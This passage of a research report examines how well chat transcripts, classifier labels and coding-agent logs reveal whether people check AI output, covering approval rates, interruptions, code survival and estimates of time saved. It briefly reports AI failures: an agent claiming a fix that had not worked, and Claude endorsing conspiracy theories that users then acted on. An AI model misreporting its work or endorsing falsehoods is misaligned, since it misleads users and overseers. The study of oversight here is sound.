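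The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the observed rate is 13.5% and sensitivity is 0.80, a specificity of 0.87 gives a true rate of 0.7%, while 0.95 gives 11.3%. Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that both people and the model have labelled. By their variance formula, a calibration set of 100 randomly chosen conversations would leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points around the 5% in the example, and a set of 1,000 would leave about 3 points.

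A correction based on another study's error rates remains valid on new data if the classifier's mistakes depend only on the true label, but the pilot gives reason to doubt that this holds between WildChat and Claude traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) took its classifiers from earlier research on ChatGPT and relied on that research to validate them. This saves labour, but it doesn't measure whether the classifiers perform differently on the new conversations.

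*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that error rates measured in one setting can be badly misleading in another. Fiedler tested models that grade other models' answers and measured their quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. A value near 0 means that the grader does little better than chance, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09 on another's. Using shared error rates to compare models on biology could therefore favor the wrong model with apparent confidence.

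Labeling errors can distort claims that people check less than they used to. If the model's sensitivity stays at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.90, a fall in visible checking from 10% to 5% appears as a fall from 17% to 13.5%. The reported rate drops by only about a fifth, although the true rate halves. If specificity improves from 0.90 to 0.92 between two studies, the reported rate falls by nearly 2 points even when users behave as before.

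Without ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what happened, nobody can calculate the error rates required by the formula. The outside groups in the pilot had no such record. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having authorised staff label a random sample, much as its reviewers did with 200 conversations in 2024.

Labels from human readers would still show only whether the classifier detects checking that is visible in the chat. Suppose users check a response in 60% of conversations but mention it in only a tenth of those. People who read the transcripts would find checking in 6% of conversations. A perfect correction would bring the classifier's figure to 6% as well, and both would miss the checking in the other 54%.

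### How the alternatives compare

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two people judging whether users had completed their tasks agreed on 62% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.25. The model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample deliberately included many conversations with rare labels. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the two people would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all conversations.

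On dissatisfaction, a subject related to checking, a model can also agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *WildFeedback* reports a kappa of 0.50 between the model and people, and 0.54 between two people. Human readers would therefore have been only slightly more consistent than the model, and they could not practically label 250,000 conversations for each new question.

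Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the chat, but people may forget what they checked or claim to be more careful than they are. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Someone who expects a summary to be reliable may likewise remember a quick glance as a proper review.

Model labels are easiest to defend when researchers use fixed categories and let Claude answer that it cannot tell. Anthropic recommends either offering that option or first using a separate classifier to remove conversations to which the question does not apply. Shao and colleagues included that option in their question about engagement, but it also covers conversations that produced no output for the user to engage with. Separate answers for "no output" and "cannot tell" would let readers see how much is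 unknown.

In the contract cluster, Claude might find that the user made a correction in 36 conversations and, in 4 others, said they had sent the summary without reading it. It would label the other 360 "cannot tell". If all those labels were right, the share of users who checked their summary would be between 9% and 99%.

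## Looking for signs of checking in chat transcripts

Even perfectly accurate labels would help only if their categories related to checking. Four analyses of Claude conversations come closest to this, and all four combine something users wrote with an inference about what users did.

### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation, in which Claude carries out the task, and three as augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together.

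| Pattern | Counts as | What the user does | What it reveals about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Nothing |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Lets Claude do the task and passes on results, such as error messages | Somebody tried the output |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the work with Claude over several rounds | The user reacted to a response, perhaps only to its style |
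| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Nothing about whether the user verified the answer |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check or improve the user's own work | The model did the checking |

"Validation" is the easiest of these names to misread. The category includes conversations in which Claude reviews a person's work, as it would if the purchasing manager had written the contract summary and asked Claude to look for mistakes. If someone asked Claude to check text from another chatbot, that would be a form of checking AI output, but the category does not separate it from the first case.

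The Index's categories don't show how closely people supervise AI use. In its sample from November 2025, 52% of conversations counted as augmentation, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* presents as a sign that people still supervise most AI use closely. But the manager's silent session would count as directive, and therefore as automation, even though the manager spent twenty minutes comparing the summary with the contract. A person who asks five questions about tax law and believes every answer would count as learning, and therefore as augmentation.

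Feedback loops make the problem worse because they count as automation, even though a pasted error message is some of the best evidence in a transcript that a person ran what the model wrote. If more people started testing Claude's code and reporting the results, the augmentation share could fall.

Claude assigns these labels by observing who contributed what to the conversation. This is useful for studying how people divide work with a model, but the picture is becoming less complete. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

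### The AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring checking, because three of its measures concern how users evaluate responses. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours that the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company to describe safe and effective work with AI. Only 11 of them can be observed directly in a conversation. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen elsewhere, and Anthropic says they are arguably among the most consequential.

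Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each of the 11 behaviours as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Users pointed out context that Claude might be missing in 20.3% of conversations, questioned its reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%. The overlap between these behaviours is unknown, so the share of conversations with at least one of them could be as low as 20.3%, if the second and third occurred only in conversations that also had the first, or as high as 44.8%, if no conversation had more than one.

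The sample included only conversations with several rounds, so fact-checking is presumably visible in less than 8.7% of all conversations. Anthropic had people read 200 of the chats that its filter removed, and they found none of the behaviours. That review tested the filter but did not measure how often the model mislabelled the conversations that remained.

Most of the rates varied by 1 to 5 percentage points from day to day, and by 3 points or fewer across six languages. One unusual day therefore probably didn't produce the results, but the labels could still contain a constant error.

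Users refined their work over several exchanges in 85.7% of the conversations. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of those conversations, compared with 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation, but notes that the link is only a correlation. Part of the correlation may come from the definitions, since a user who replies that clause 14 says 90 days is both questioning the answer and refining it. Longer conversations also give users more chances to question Claude's reasoning.

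The finding most relevant to checking is about artifacts, which are outputs such as documents, code and apps. Claude produced an artifact in 1,209 of the conversations.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Refines over several exchanges | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
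| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People who wanted a finished product gave Claude more direction but evaluated the result less, at least in writing. The samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These users also refined their work more often than others did, so a lack of back-and-forth doesn't explain it.

Anthropic offers three possible reasons. Users may see no need to question a product that looks polished. Factual precision may matter less in app design than in a legal analysis. Or users may evaluate the product outside the chat, by running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

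The last of these deserves more weight than it might seem to, because people naturally check an app by opening it. Suppose a user opens one and reports that the save button does nothing. The user has tested the output and found a fault without disputing a factual claim or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. A classifier could easily label the message as refinement, which is more common in conversations with artifacts. Some of the apparent fall in evaluation may therefore come from measures that suit written answers better than software.

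Interviews also suggest that people do much of their checking outside the chat. *How people check Claude's work*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports interviews with 129 people who had registered for the company's AI courses. Of these, 51% described verifying Claude's output against something external, such as source documents, their own data or another person. For code, this usually involved tests. The participants were mostly experienced volunteers describing their own habits, and Anthropic did not link their answers to their conversations. The interviews can't establish why evaluation was lower in the January sample, but they show that some users habitually test output outside the chat.

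### "Adapted" and "used directly"

The Stanford group asked more directly what users do with output. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Claude gave each of nearly 250,000 conversations a single label for the user's engagement with the response. "Direct use", as explained earlier, covers users who appear to take the output as it is. The wording for the other four is roughly as follows:

- **Understand:** the user asks for explanations or more detail without changing anything yet.
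- **Adapt:** the user reworks the first version substantially to suit their own situation, possibly through further exchanges with Claude.
- **Critique:** the user takes a critical stance and asks for targeted changes.
- **Reject:** the user visibly disengages from the output.

Claude also rated the stakes of each task in four tiers, from private, easily undone work to tasks where mistakes have severe legal, financial or public consequences. "Adapt" was the most common label in every tier. Its share rose from 46% in the lowest tier to 60% in the third, then fell to 52% in the highest. "Direct use" fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. Shao and colleagues conclude that users transform and question output instead of copying it. Anthropic writes in its summary of the pilot that people "usually adapted its output rather than using it verbatim".

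A conversation can be labelled "adapt" even when the user does little adapting. In one of the group's own examples, taken from WildChat, a user asks for a comic video script about "the NK", and the model writes one about North Korea. The user replies that NK stands for Night King, a character from *Game of Thrones*, and the model writes a new script. The example fits the label's wording, since the user steered the output towards what they needed. But the model did all the rewriting, and the conversation doesn't show whether the user edited the second script, posted it unchanged or forgot about it.

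The manager's request for a shorter contract summary could get the same label even if the summary still gave the wrong notice period. The transcript supports only the narrower claim that the user asked for or contributed to another version.

The evidence for "direct use" is even weaker. In Shao and colleagues' example, the model returns the requested story and the conversation ends without a correction. They note that unmodified use is probably rarer than their figures suggest, because people may edit the output later. The figures can also miss unmodified use, since someone who asks for five versions and pastes the fifth into an email unread would probably count as adapting.

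The pattern across tiers has a similar weakness. Conversations about the highest-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the lowest. People may well take more care with serious work, and the extra turns could reflect that, but longer conversations also have more room for the kind of follow-up that produces an "adapt" label.

The share of the label "understand" rose from 11% in the third tier to 21% in the highest, and Shao and colleagues interpret this rise in two opposite ways. In their results, they take it to mean that users scrutinise high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, they warn that the shift from adapting and critiquing towards merely understanding might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Either could be true, because a person who asks Claude to explain a liability clause may be looking for a flaw or may not know what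 the clause means.

Claude labelled 72% of the study's conversations "human leads, AI assists", which Anthropic summarises by saying that people usually "direct and oversee the work". This figure is weaker evidence of checking than it appears, because the label requires only that the AI needs human input to complete the task. The label would apply even if a user supplied every fact for a report and never read the report.

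Another part of the study gives clearer evidence of corrections. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong output, in 49.7% of conversations. In about half of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, the user tried to repair the problem. Some repairs were visible checking, such as correcting a factual error, but others were not, such as pasting in text from a web page that Claude could not open. Counting only corrections of Claude's claims would measure visible checking better than any of the five engagement labels.

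### What screen recordings add

Researchers can use recordings of people at work to test how far the words "adapted" and "used" depend on what researchers can see. In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals who used Claude and other AI tools on problems from their own jobs. Two people then labelled 692 responses to AI output based on the recordings. The professionals adopted the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%.

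The two studies count different things, so their seemingly opposite results can't be compared directly. Hayati and colleagues labelled individual outputs, while the Stanford group labelled whole conversations. If somebody revises a marketing text with Claude three times and then publishes it unchanged, the Stanford group could label the conversation "adapted" while Hayati and colleagues count the final output as adopted. Hayati and colleagues also paid their volunteers and encouraged them to use the AI often. The 65.9% therefore shouldn't be read as a correction to the Stanford figures or as a rate of unchecked use.

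The recordings show work that would not appear in a chat log. One architect took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt it in Revit, a building design program, keeping the zoning but changing the layout around the lobby and storage areas. Lawyers modified 41% of the outputs they acted on, about twice the rate in any other field, so the overall rate across fields would be weak evidence of how the purchasing manager's legal department treats a summary.

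Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could tell from different records how the professionals had responded to AI outputs. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. With chat logs alone, the models scored 0.07 lower than with video on rejected outputs, but 0.07 higher on adopted outputs and 0.01 higher on modified ones.

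The chat log was worse than video at showing that someone had discarded the output, probably because people often do this in other software or without comment, but it was not worse in every respect. The models also made labelling errors with video. Their best overall score from video was 0.71, even though it showed how the professional responded.

### Users who come back and mention what they did

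A chat transcript sometimes contains the outcome because the user returns and reports it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) relied on such reports in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. They use "disempowerment" for situations in which people hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

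Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, which seldom show what users did afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could lead to disempowerment. Severe potential was rare, and its most common form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

In one cluster of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic partner or interest, and Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, with users returning immediately for the next instruction. The paper's description of the cluster says that users accepted the messages word for word or with minimal changes, but elsewhere the paper says only that they "appear to" do so.

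The more cautious wording is right. If a user comes back with the partner's reply, we can reasonably infer that the user sent something. But the user could have changed the message first, and Claude couldn't know unless the user pasted in the version they sent.

Sharma and colleagues also found cases in which users reported acting on Claude's output. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Others had taken real-world actions based on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These reports are stronger evidence than a label inferred from a user's silence, but they come only from people who chose to mention what happened.

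Transcripts can give a misleading rate of regret because only some users return to report what happened. Suppose 100 people send a message that Claude wrote, and 10 of them regret it. Half of those 10 return to the conversation and mention sending it, but only a tenth of the other 90 do. The transcripts then contain 14 confirmed cases of sending, 5 of them with regret, so a researcher would calculate a regret rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%. If embarrassed users tended not to return, the transcripts would understate regret instead.

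User ratings also depend on timing. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. But according to Anthropic's summary of the research, users tended to rate these conversations poorly when they appeared to have acted on the outputs. A user may give a thumbs-up only because an answer was pleasant to read, so the rating is poor evidence that they checked it.

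### Bounds on the true rate

People who check a response have more reason to return to the chat if they find an error than if they find nothing wrong. The checking visible in transcripts is therefore an incomplete sample of all checking, biased toward checks that found errors. Researchers can still work out what a given rate of visible checking implies.

Suppose 20% of sessions contain visible checking, and all the labels are right. The other 80% are silent sessions. The total share of sessions with checking is:

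total = visible + (1 − visible) × hidden

Here "hidden" is the share of silent sessions in which the person checked the output without leaving a trace. The true rate of checking can lie anywhere from 20%, if nobody in those sessions checked, to 100%, if everybody did. A larger sample will not narrow this range, because it only makes the 20% estimate more precise.

Evidence about the sessions whose transcripts show no sign of checking would narrow this range. If recordings or surveys showed that people checked the output in 30% to 60% of those sessions, the share of all sessions with checking would be between 44% and 68%.

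Trends are even less certain than levels, because the hidden share can change at the same time as the visible one. In this example, the two move in opposite directions:

| | Visible checking | Silent sessions | Silent sessions with hidden checking | Total with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Second year | 12% | 88% | 60% | 64.8% |

Total checking rises from 60% to about 65%, even though visible checking falls by two fifths. Someone who had only the transcripts would probably report that people were becoming careless. Without information about the sessions that show no checking, the same fall in visible checking is compatible with any change in total checking from a drop of 88 percentage points to a rise of 80.

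The hidden share would only have to rise to 54.5%, not 60%, to cancel the fall and keep the total at 60% in the second year.

This could happen just because the model got better. Suppose people check the output in 60% of sessions in both years, but mention it in the chat only when they find an error. In the first year, they find an error in a third of the sessions they check, so checking is visible in 20% of all sessions. In the second year, the model makes fewer mistakes and they find an error in a fifth of the sessions they check, so checking is visible in only 12% of all sessions, even though people check just as often.

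The same arithmetic applies to differences between groups, such as the gap in fact-checking that Anthropic found for artifacts. Users visibly checked facts in 9.2% of conversations without an artifact and 5.5% of those with one. If users also checked facts outside the chat in half of the remaining conversations without an artifact, the total for that group would be 54.6%. Conversations with an artifact would reach the same total if users checked facts outside the chat in 52% of the remainder. A difference of two percentage points in outside checking would therefore erase the gap.

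## What approvals, edits and tests in coding-agent logs show

To narrow such ranges, researchers need evidence about people who write nothing in the chat about checking. Usage logs come closest to providing this evidence in software development, because a coding agent works on the project's files. The tool can record each change the agent proposes, whether the user approves it, when the user interrupts, and each run of the project's tests. These tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. Some tools also record the commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. The purchasing manager took the comparable steps outside the chat, in Word, in email and on the phone.

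Code is also easier to check than most work. Anthropic notes in its study of agent autonomy that people can run software, compare versions and review changes before release, while verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. If an event in a coding log doesn't prove that somebody checked the work, the equivalent event in an office program's log probably won't either.

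### One session with two explanations

Suppose a developer at the purchasing manager's firm maintains a program that sends staff reminders before contracts renew. The reminders have been going out too late, so the developer asks a coding agent to fix the program.

| Time | Event in the log | With careful review | Without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer describes the problem | Has already traced the likely cause | Is passing on a colleague's complaint |
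| 10:02 | The agent proposes changing 14 lines | Starts reading | Is answering email |
| 10:05 | The developer approves the change | Has read all 14 lines | Notices the prompt and clicks |
| 10:06 | The agent runs 42 tests, and all pass | Looks up whether the tests cover 90-day notice periods | Sees the word "passed" |
| 10:19 | The developer writes "commit it" | Has tried the program on three real contracts | Has been to get coffee |
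| A week later | All 14 lines are still in the program | Knows why they work | Has not looked at them since |

Both explanations fit every log entry. The outcome doesn't show which is true either, because the code is the same in both cases and, if correct, sends the reminders on time whether or not anyone read it. The two developers' records would differ only if the code were wrong, because the careful one would probably object to it or edit it.

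An objection is much stronger evidence that a developer reviewed a change than silence is that they didn't. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and developers review half of all changes. They object to 80% of the faulty changes they review and to 5% of the faulty changes they don't review, perhaps because the program crashes. They never object to correct code. After an objection, the chance that the developer reviewed the change is 94%. After silence, it is 48%, barely below the initial 50%. If agents improve until only one change in a hundred is faulty, the chance after silence is 49.8%.

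### Approvals

For most of its history, Claude Code has by default asked the user to approve each action before taking it. An approval proves that somebody responded to the prompt. Because it comes before the action, approving a command to run the tests doesn't show that the person reviewed the code or the test results.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because someone who reads every prompt will also approve 97% if 97% are harmless.

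Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so attention may not explain all of the difference. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, shows a similar pattern. Agents' requests to leave planning and begin work made up 0.1% of all actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted.

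Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people read what they approve. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid professional testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting a real database might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence that people often click "approve" without reading much. The rate doesn't measure how carefully the same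 people would review finished code.

Many approvals never reach the log. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The number of logged human approvals will therefore drop that month, even if developers kept reading as much code as before.

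### Interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that more experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval more often and also interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. The study measured interruptions per turn, which is the stretch of work between a prompt and the point where the agent stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

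Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Interruptions are evidence that some of them are watching, because a person has to be present to stop an agent halfway through a task. But experienced users may interrupt more partly because of their approval settings. A user who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

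The comparison may also be between different kinds of people, with the heaviest users working differently from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to checking. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
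|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing by hand | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt Claude to correct it or add context in about 3% of turns. People who stop the agent to test by hand are checking its work, but the log does not record those tests.

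Fewer interruptions are also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, because they paid less attention, or both.

Most objections in coding sessions come after the agent has finished its turn. In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. This is some of the clearest evidence of checking that a log can contain, since the user must have run the program and looked at the result. But a correction can also just add information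 the user forgot to give, so the 45.7% doesn't measure how often users checked. Even so, a study that counted only interruptions would miss most of the evidence of checking.

### Test runs and "verified" success

When an agent runs tests, it checks the code, but no human has to take part. A person may have written the tests years earlier, or the agent may have just written them itself, in which case they can repeat its mistakes. If the agent wrongly assumes that every contract has a 30-day notice period, it may write the same assumption into its tests, and the code will pass them.

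A log full of test runs may reflect less human checking, because people can ask the agent to check for them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions in the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers hand over part of the work of understanding and validating code. The request "run the tests again" shows that a person wanted a check, but not whether they looked at what the tests cover.

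A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analysing data. Anthropic compared these labels with telemetry on whether the session had added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had done so.

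This agreement gives good reason to trust the label for code changes, although it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes received some other label. It doesn't give reason to trust labels for review. Software can count changed lines even if nobody mentions them, but it doesn't record that a developer read 14 lines and found nothing wrong. If a model labelled the reminder session "user reviewed the code", nobody could check that label against the telemetry.

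The study's strictest measure of a good result is called "verified success", which could mislead readers into thinking that a person checked the work. A session qualifies if a model classifies the user's goal as achieved and finds at least one firm sign of it, such as a matching commit, passing tests or a user's statement that the work is right. The reminder session would qualify under both explanations, since the tests passed and the agent committed the change.

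Sessions by users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The model based these ratings partly on what users asked Claude to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so people who check visibly are more likely to be rated as experts. The gap therefore can't show that experts succeed because they check more. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software professionals, but Anthropic suggests that they may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

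### Pauses

Logs also record the time between events, which can rule out a full reading of the agent's output in some sessions but can't confirm one. In the Claude Code study, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who replies to a turn of that length after one minute can't have read it all, unless they read along while the agent was writing. Thirteen minutes is enough time to read everything, but the person may have spent it doing something else.

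Researchers sometimes exclude long pauses from their analysis. Baumann and colleagues, for example, leave out idle periods of more than two minutes when they calculate session length. This is sensible for measuring active work, but it also removes time in which a developer could have read a long change.

### What programmers did after pressing "accept"

Researchers faced the same problem with earlier tools. At launch, GitHub Copilot suggested code in grey text as the programmer typed, and the programmer could accept a suggestion with one key. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) found that users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. GitHub also recorded whether accepted code was still there after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

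The team compared these measures with survey answers from about 2,000 users. The acceptance rate predicted how productive people felt better than any other measure, including how long the code survived, though the correlation was only 0.24. This supports using acceptance as a rough guide to how helpful people find a tool, but it doesn't show whether they had checked the code.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers at a large organisation what they had been doing between clicks. Each spent about 12 minutes on a programming task with Copilot, then immediately watched a recording of the session and labelled each short segment with an activity, such as "writing new code" or "verifying a suggestion". Verifying suggestions took the largest share of their time, 22.4% on average.

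Programmers in the study often accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it and planned to return to it later, which the researchers call "deferring thought". They did this perhaps to see the code with syntax highlighting or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. In 53.2% of cases, they verified the code immediately after accepting it. They took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept such a suggestion after seeing it, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when the researchers included the checking that came afterwards. Acceptance times alone would therefore leave out nearly four fifths of the total.

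Edits were an equally poor guide to whether programmers had checked the code. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted with deferred thought, but only 18% of those they had verified first. A researcher who treated edits as the sign of checking would therefore miss most of the suggestions that programmers had checked before accepting. The study was small, and about half the participants had never used Copilot before, so its percentages may not apply to other programmers. But it shows that programmers can check code either before or after accepting it.

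Mozannar and colleagues recommended measuring how much accepted code survives after a set time, such as ten minutes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) shows how much difference this can make. Users initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but the rate fell to 49.1% when the researchers excluded the roughly one in four accepted suggestions that users had later deleted or changed by half or more.

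### What has replaced acceptance rates

An agent can change dozens of files while the user does something else, so records of users accepting single suggestions now describe little of the work. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two newer measures used by the company Cursor. The "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's project after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. A pasted error message counts against the agent, while a user moving on to the next feature is "a strong signal the agent did ...". This second measure may work for comparing two versions of a product, but it would also count users as satisfied if they moved on without reading the code.

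Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Their method replays the agent's recorded edits and attributes later differences to the human, so it could count an automatic formatter's changes as human edits. The figure also leaves out some of the clearest rejections, because a session's log is never published if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely.

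In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues say that either better code or less scrutiny could explain the higher survival rate. Their security scan gives some support to the scrutiny explanation, since it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost wholly by agents and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two groups may have worked on different kinds of software.

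Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the April 2026 release of SWE-chat, 44.3% of agents' code survived into commits, and by September the figure was 15 percentage points higher. Over the same period, the dataset more than tripled in size and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved or users may have become less critical, but a different mix of people and tools could also have raised the figure.

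Other measures use pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that other people can review before somebody merges them. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, of which project maintainers merged 83.8%. Cursor reports that in June 2026, 67% of its cloud agents' pull requests from one-turn conversations were merged, compared with 59% of those from conversations with twelve or more turns. A merge shows that the project accepted the code, but not that anybody read it.

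GitHub records who reviewed a pull request. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026 and found a human reviewer other than the author in 55.7% of them. This is the closest measure of human checking here, but it can overcount, because a listed reviewer may have approved the code without reading it. It can also undercount, because it leaves out developers who read every line before merging their own pull requests.

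Developers may still check code that they never formally approve. In spring 2026, Cursor published figures showing that the share of developers who let its agents create commits without a manual acceptance step had risen from 10% to around 40% in a month. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, described them as developers who "no longer personally check the code", but the figures show only that they no longer click to accept it. With that setting, the developer in the reminder example would have had nothing to approve at 10:05, but could still have spent the next 15 minutes trying the program on real contracts.

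## Estimating time saved and success when review is missing

Those 15 minutes would also be missing from most estimates of how much time the agent saved. Researchers now use transcripts to estimate how much faster people work with AI and how often the AI succeeds, and some base economic forecasts on the results. Time spent checking reduces the time saved, and errors found later reduce the success rate, but neither appears in a transcript unless the user mentions it.

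### How a model estimates time from a transcript

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations from personal accounts and made two estimates for each. The first was how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need to do the work without AI. The second was how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude. The time saved is then:

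saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would take 1.4 hours without AI and that people saved about 80% of that time. In the most extreme cases, it estimated that users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum planning that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

Both figures are estimates rather than measurements. The instructions for the second have Claude consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic reading speeds, time spent reviewing output and, if directly relevant, time spent running code or carrying out suggestions outside the conversation. Claude has to guess at most of this. Anthropic says the study cannot account for time people spend on a task outside the conversation, including validating Claude's work, and may therefore overstate the savings.

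Anthropic tested the first estimate in two ways. Rewording the question made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the answers to different wordings on samples of 1,800 conversations. The harder test used 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects, for which developers had recorded both their own forecasts and the actual time. On a logarithmic scale, the developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual times, compared with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.50 for the developers and 0.44 for Claude. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

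This is decent evidence that Claude can tell long software tasks from short ones, although it overestimated the short ones and underestimated the long ones. The tickets tested only Claude's predictions of task length, not its estimates of how many minutes a user spends with AI, which should include review time.

Randomised experiments have typically found smaller savings. Anthropic cites results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as cases where AI slowed people down. It suggests the difference could come from work people do after the chat, or from the experiments' use of older models.

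### Adding review time to the estimate

An average task of 1.4 hours takes 84 minutes, and a saving of 80% cuts it to 17. Suppose the purchasing manager's contract summary fits these averages. The manager then spends 20 minutes comparing the summary with the contract and 5 minutes correcting it, which gives:

saving = 1 − (17 + 25) / 84 = 50%

The manager finishes twice as fast as without AI, instead of five times as fast. Each further minute of review reduces the time saved by 1.2 percentage points. When review reaches 67 minutes, using AI takes as long as writing the summary alone.

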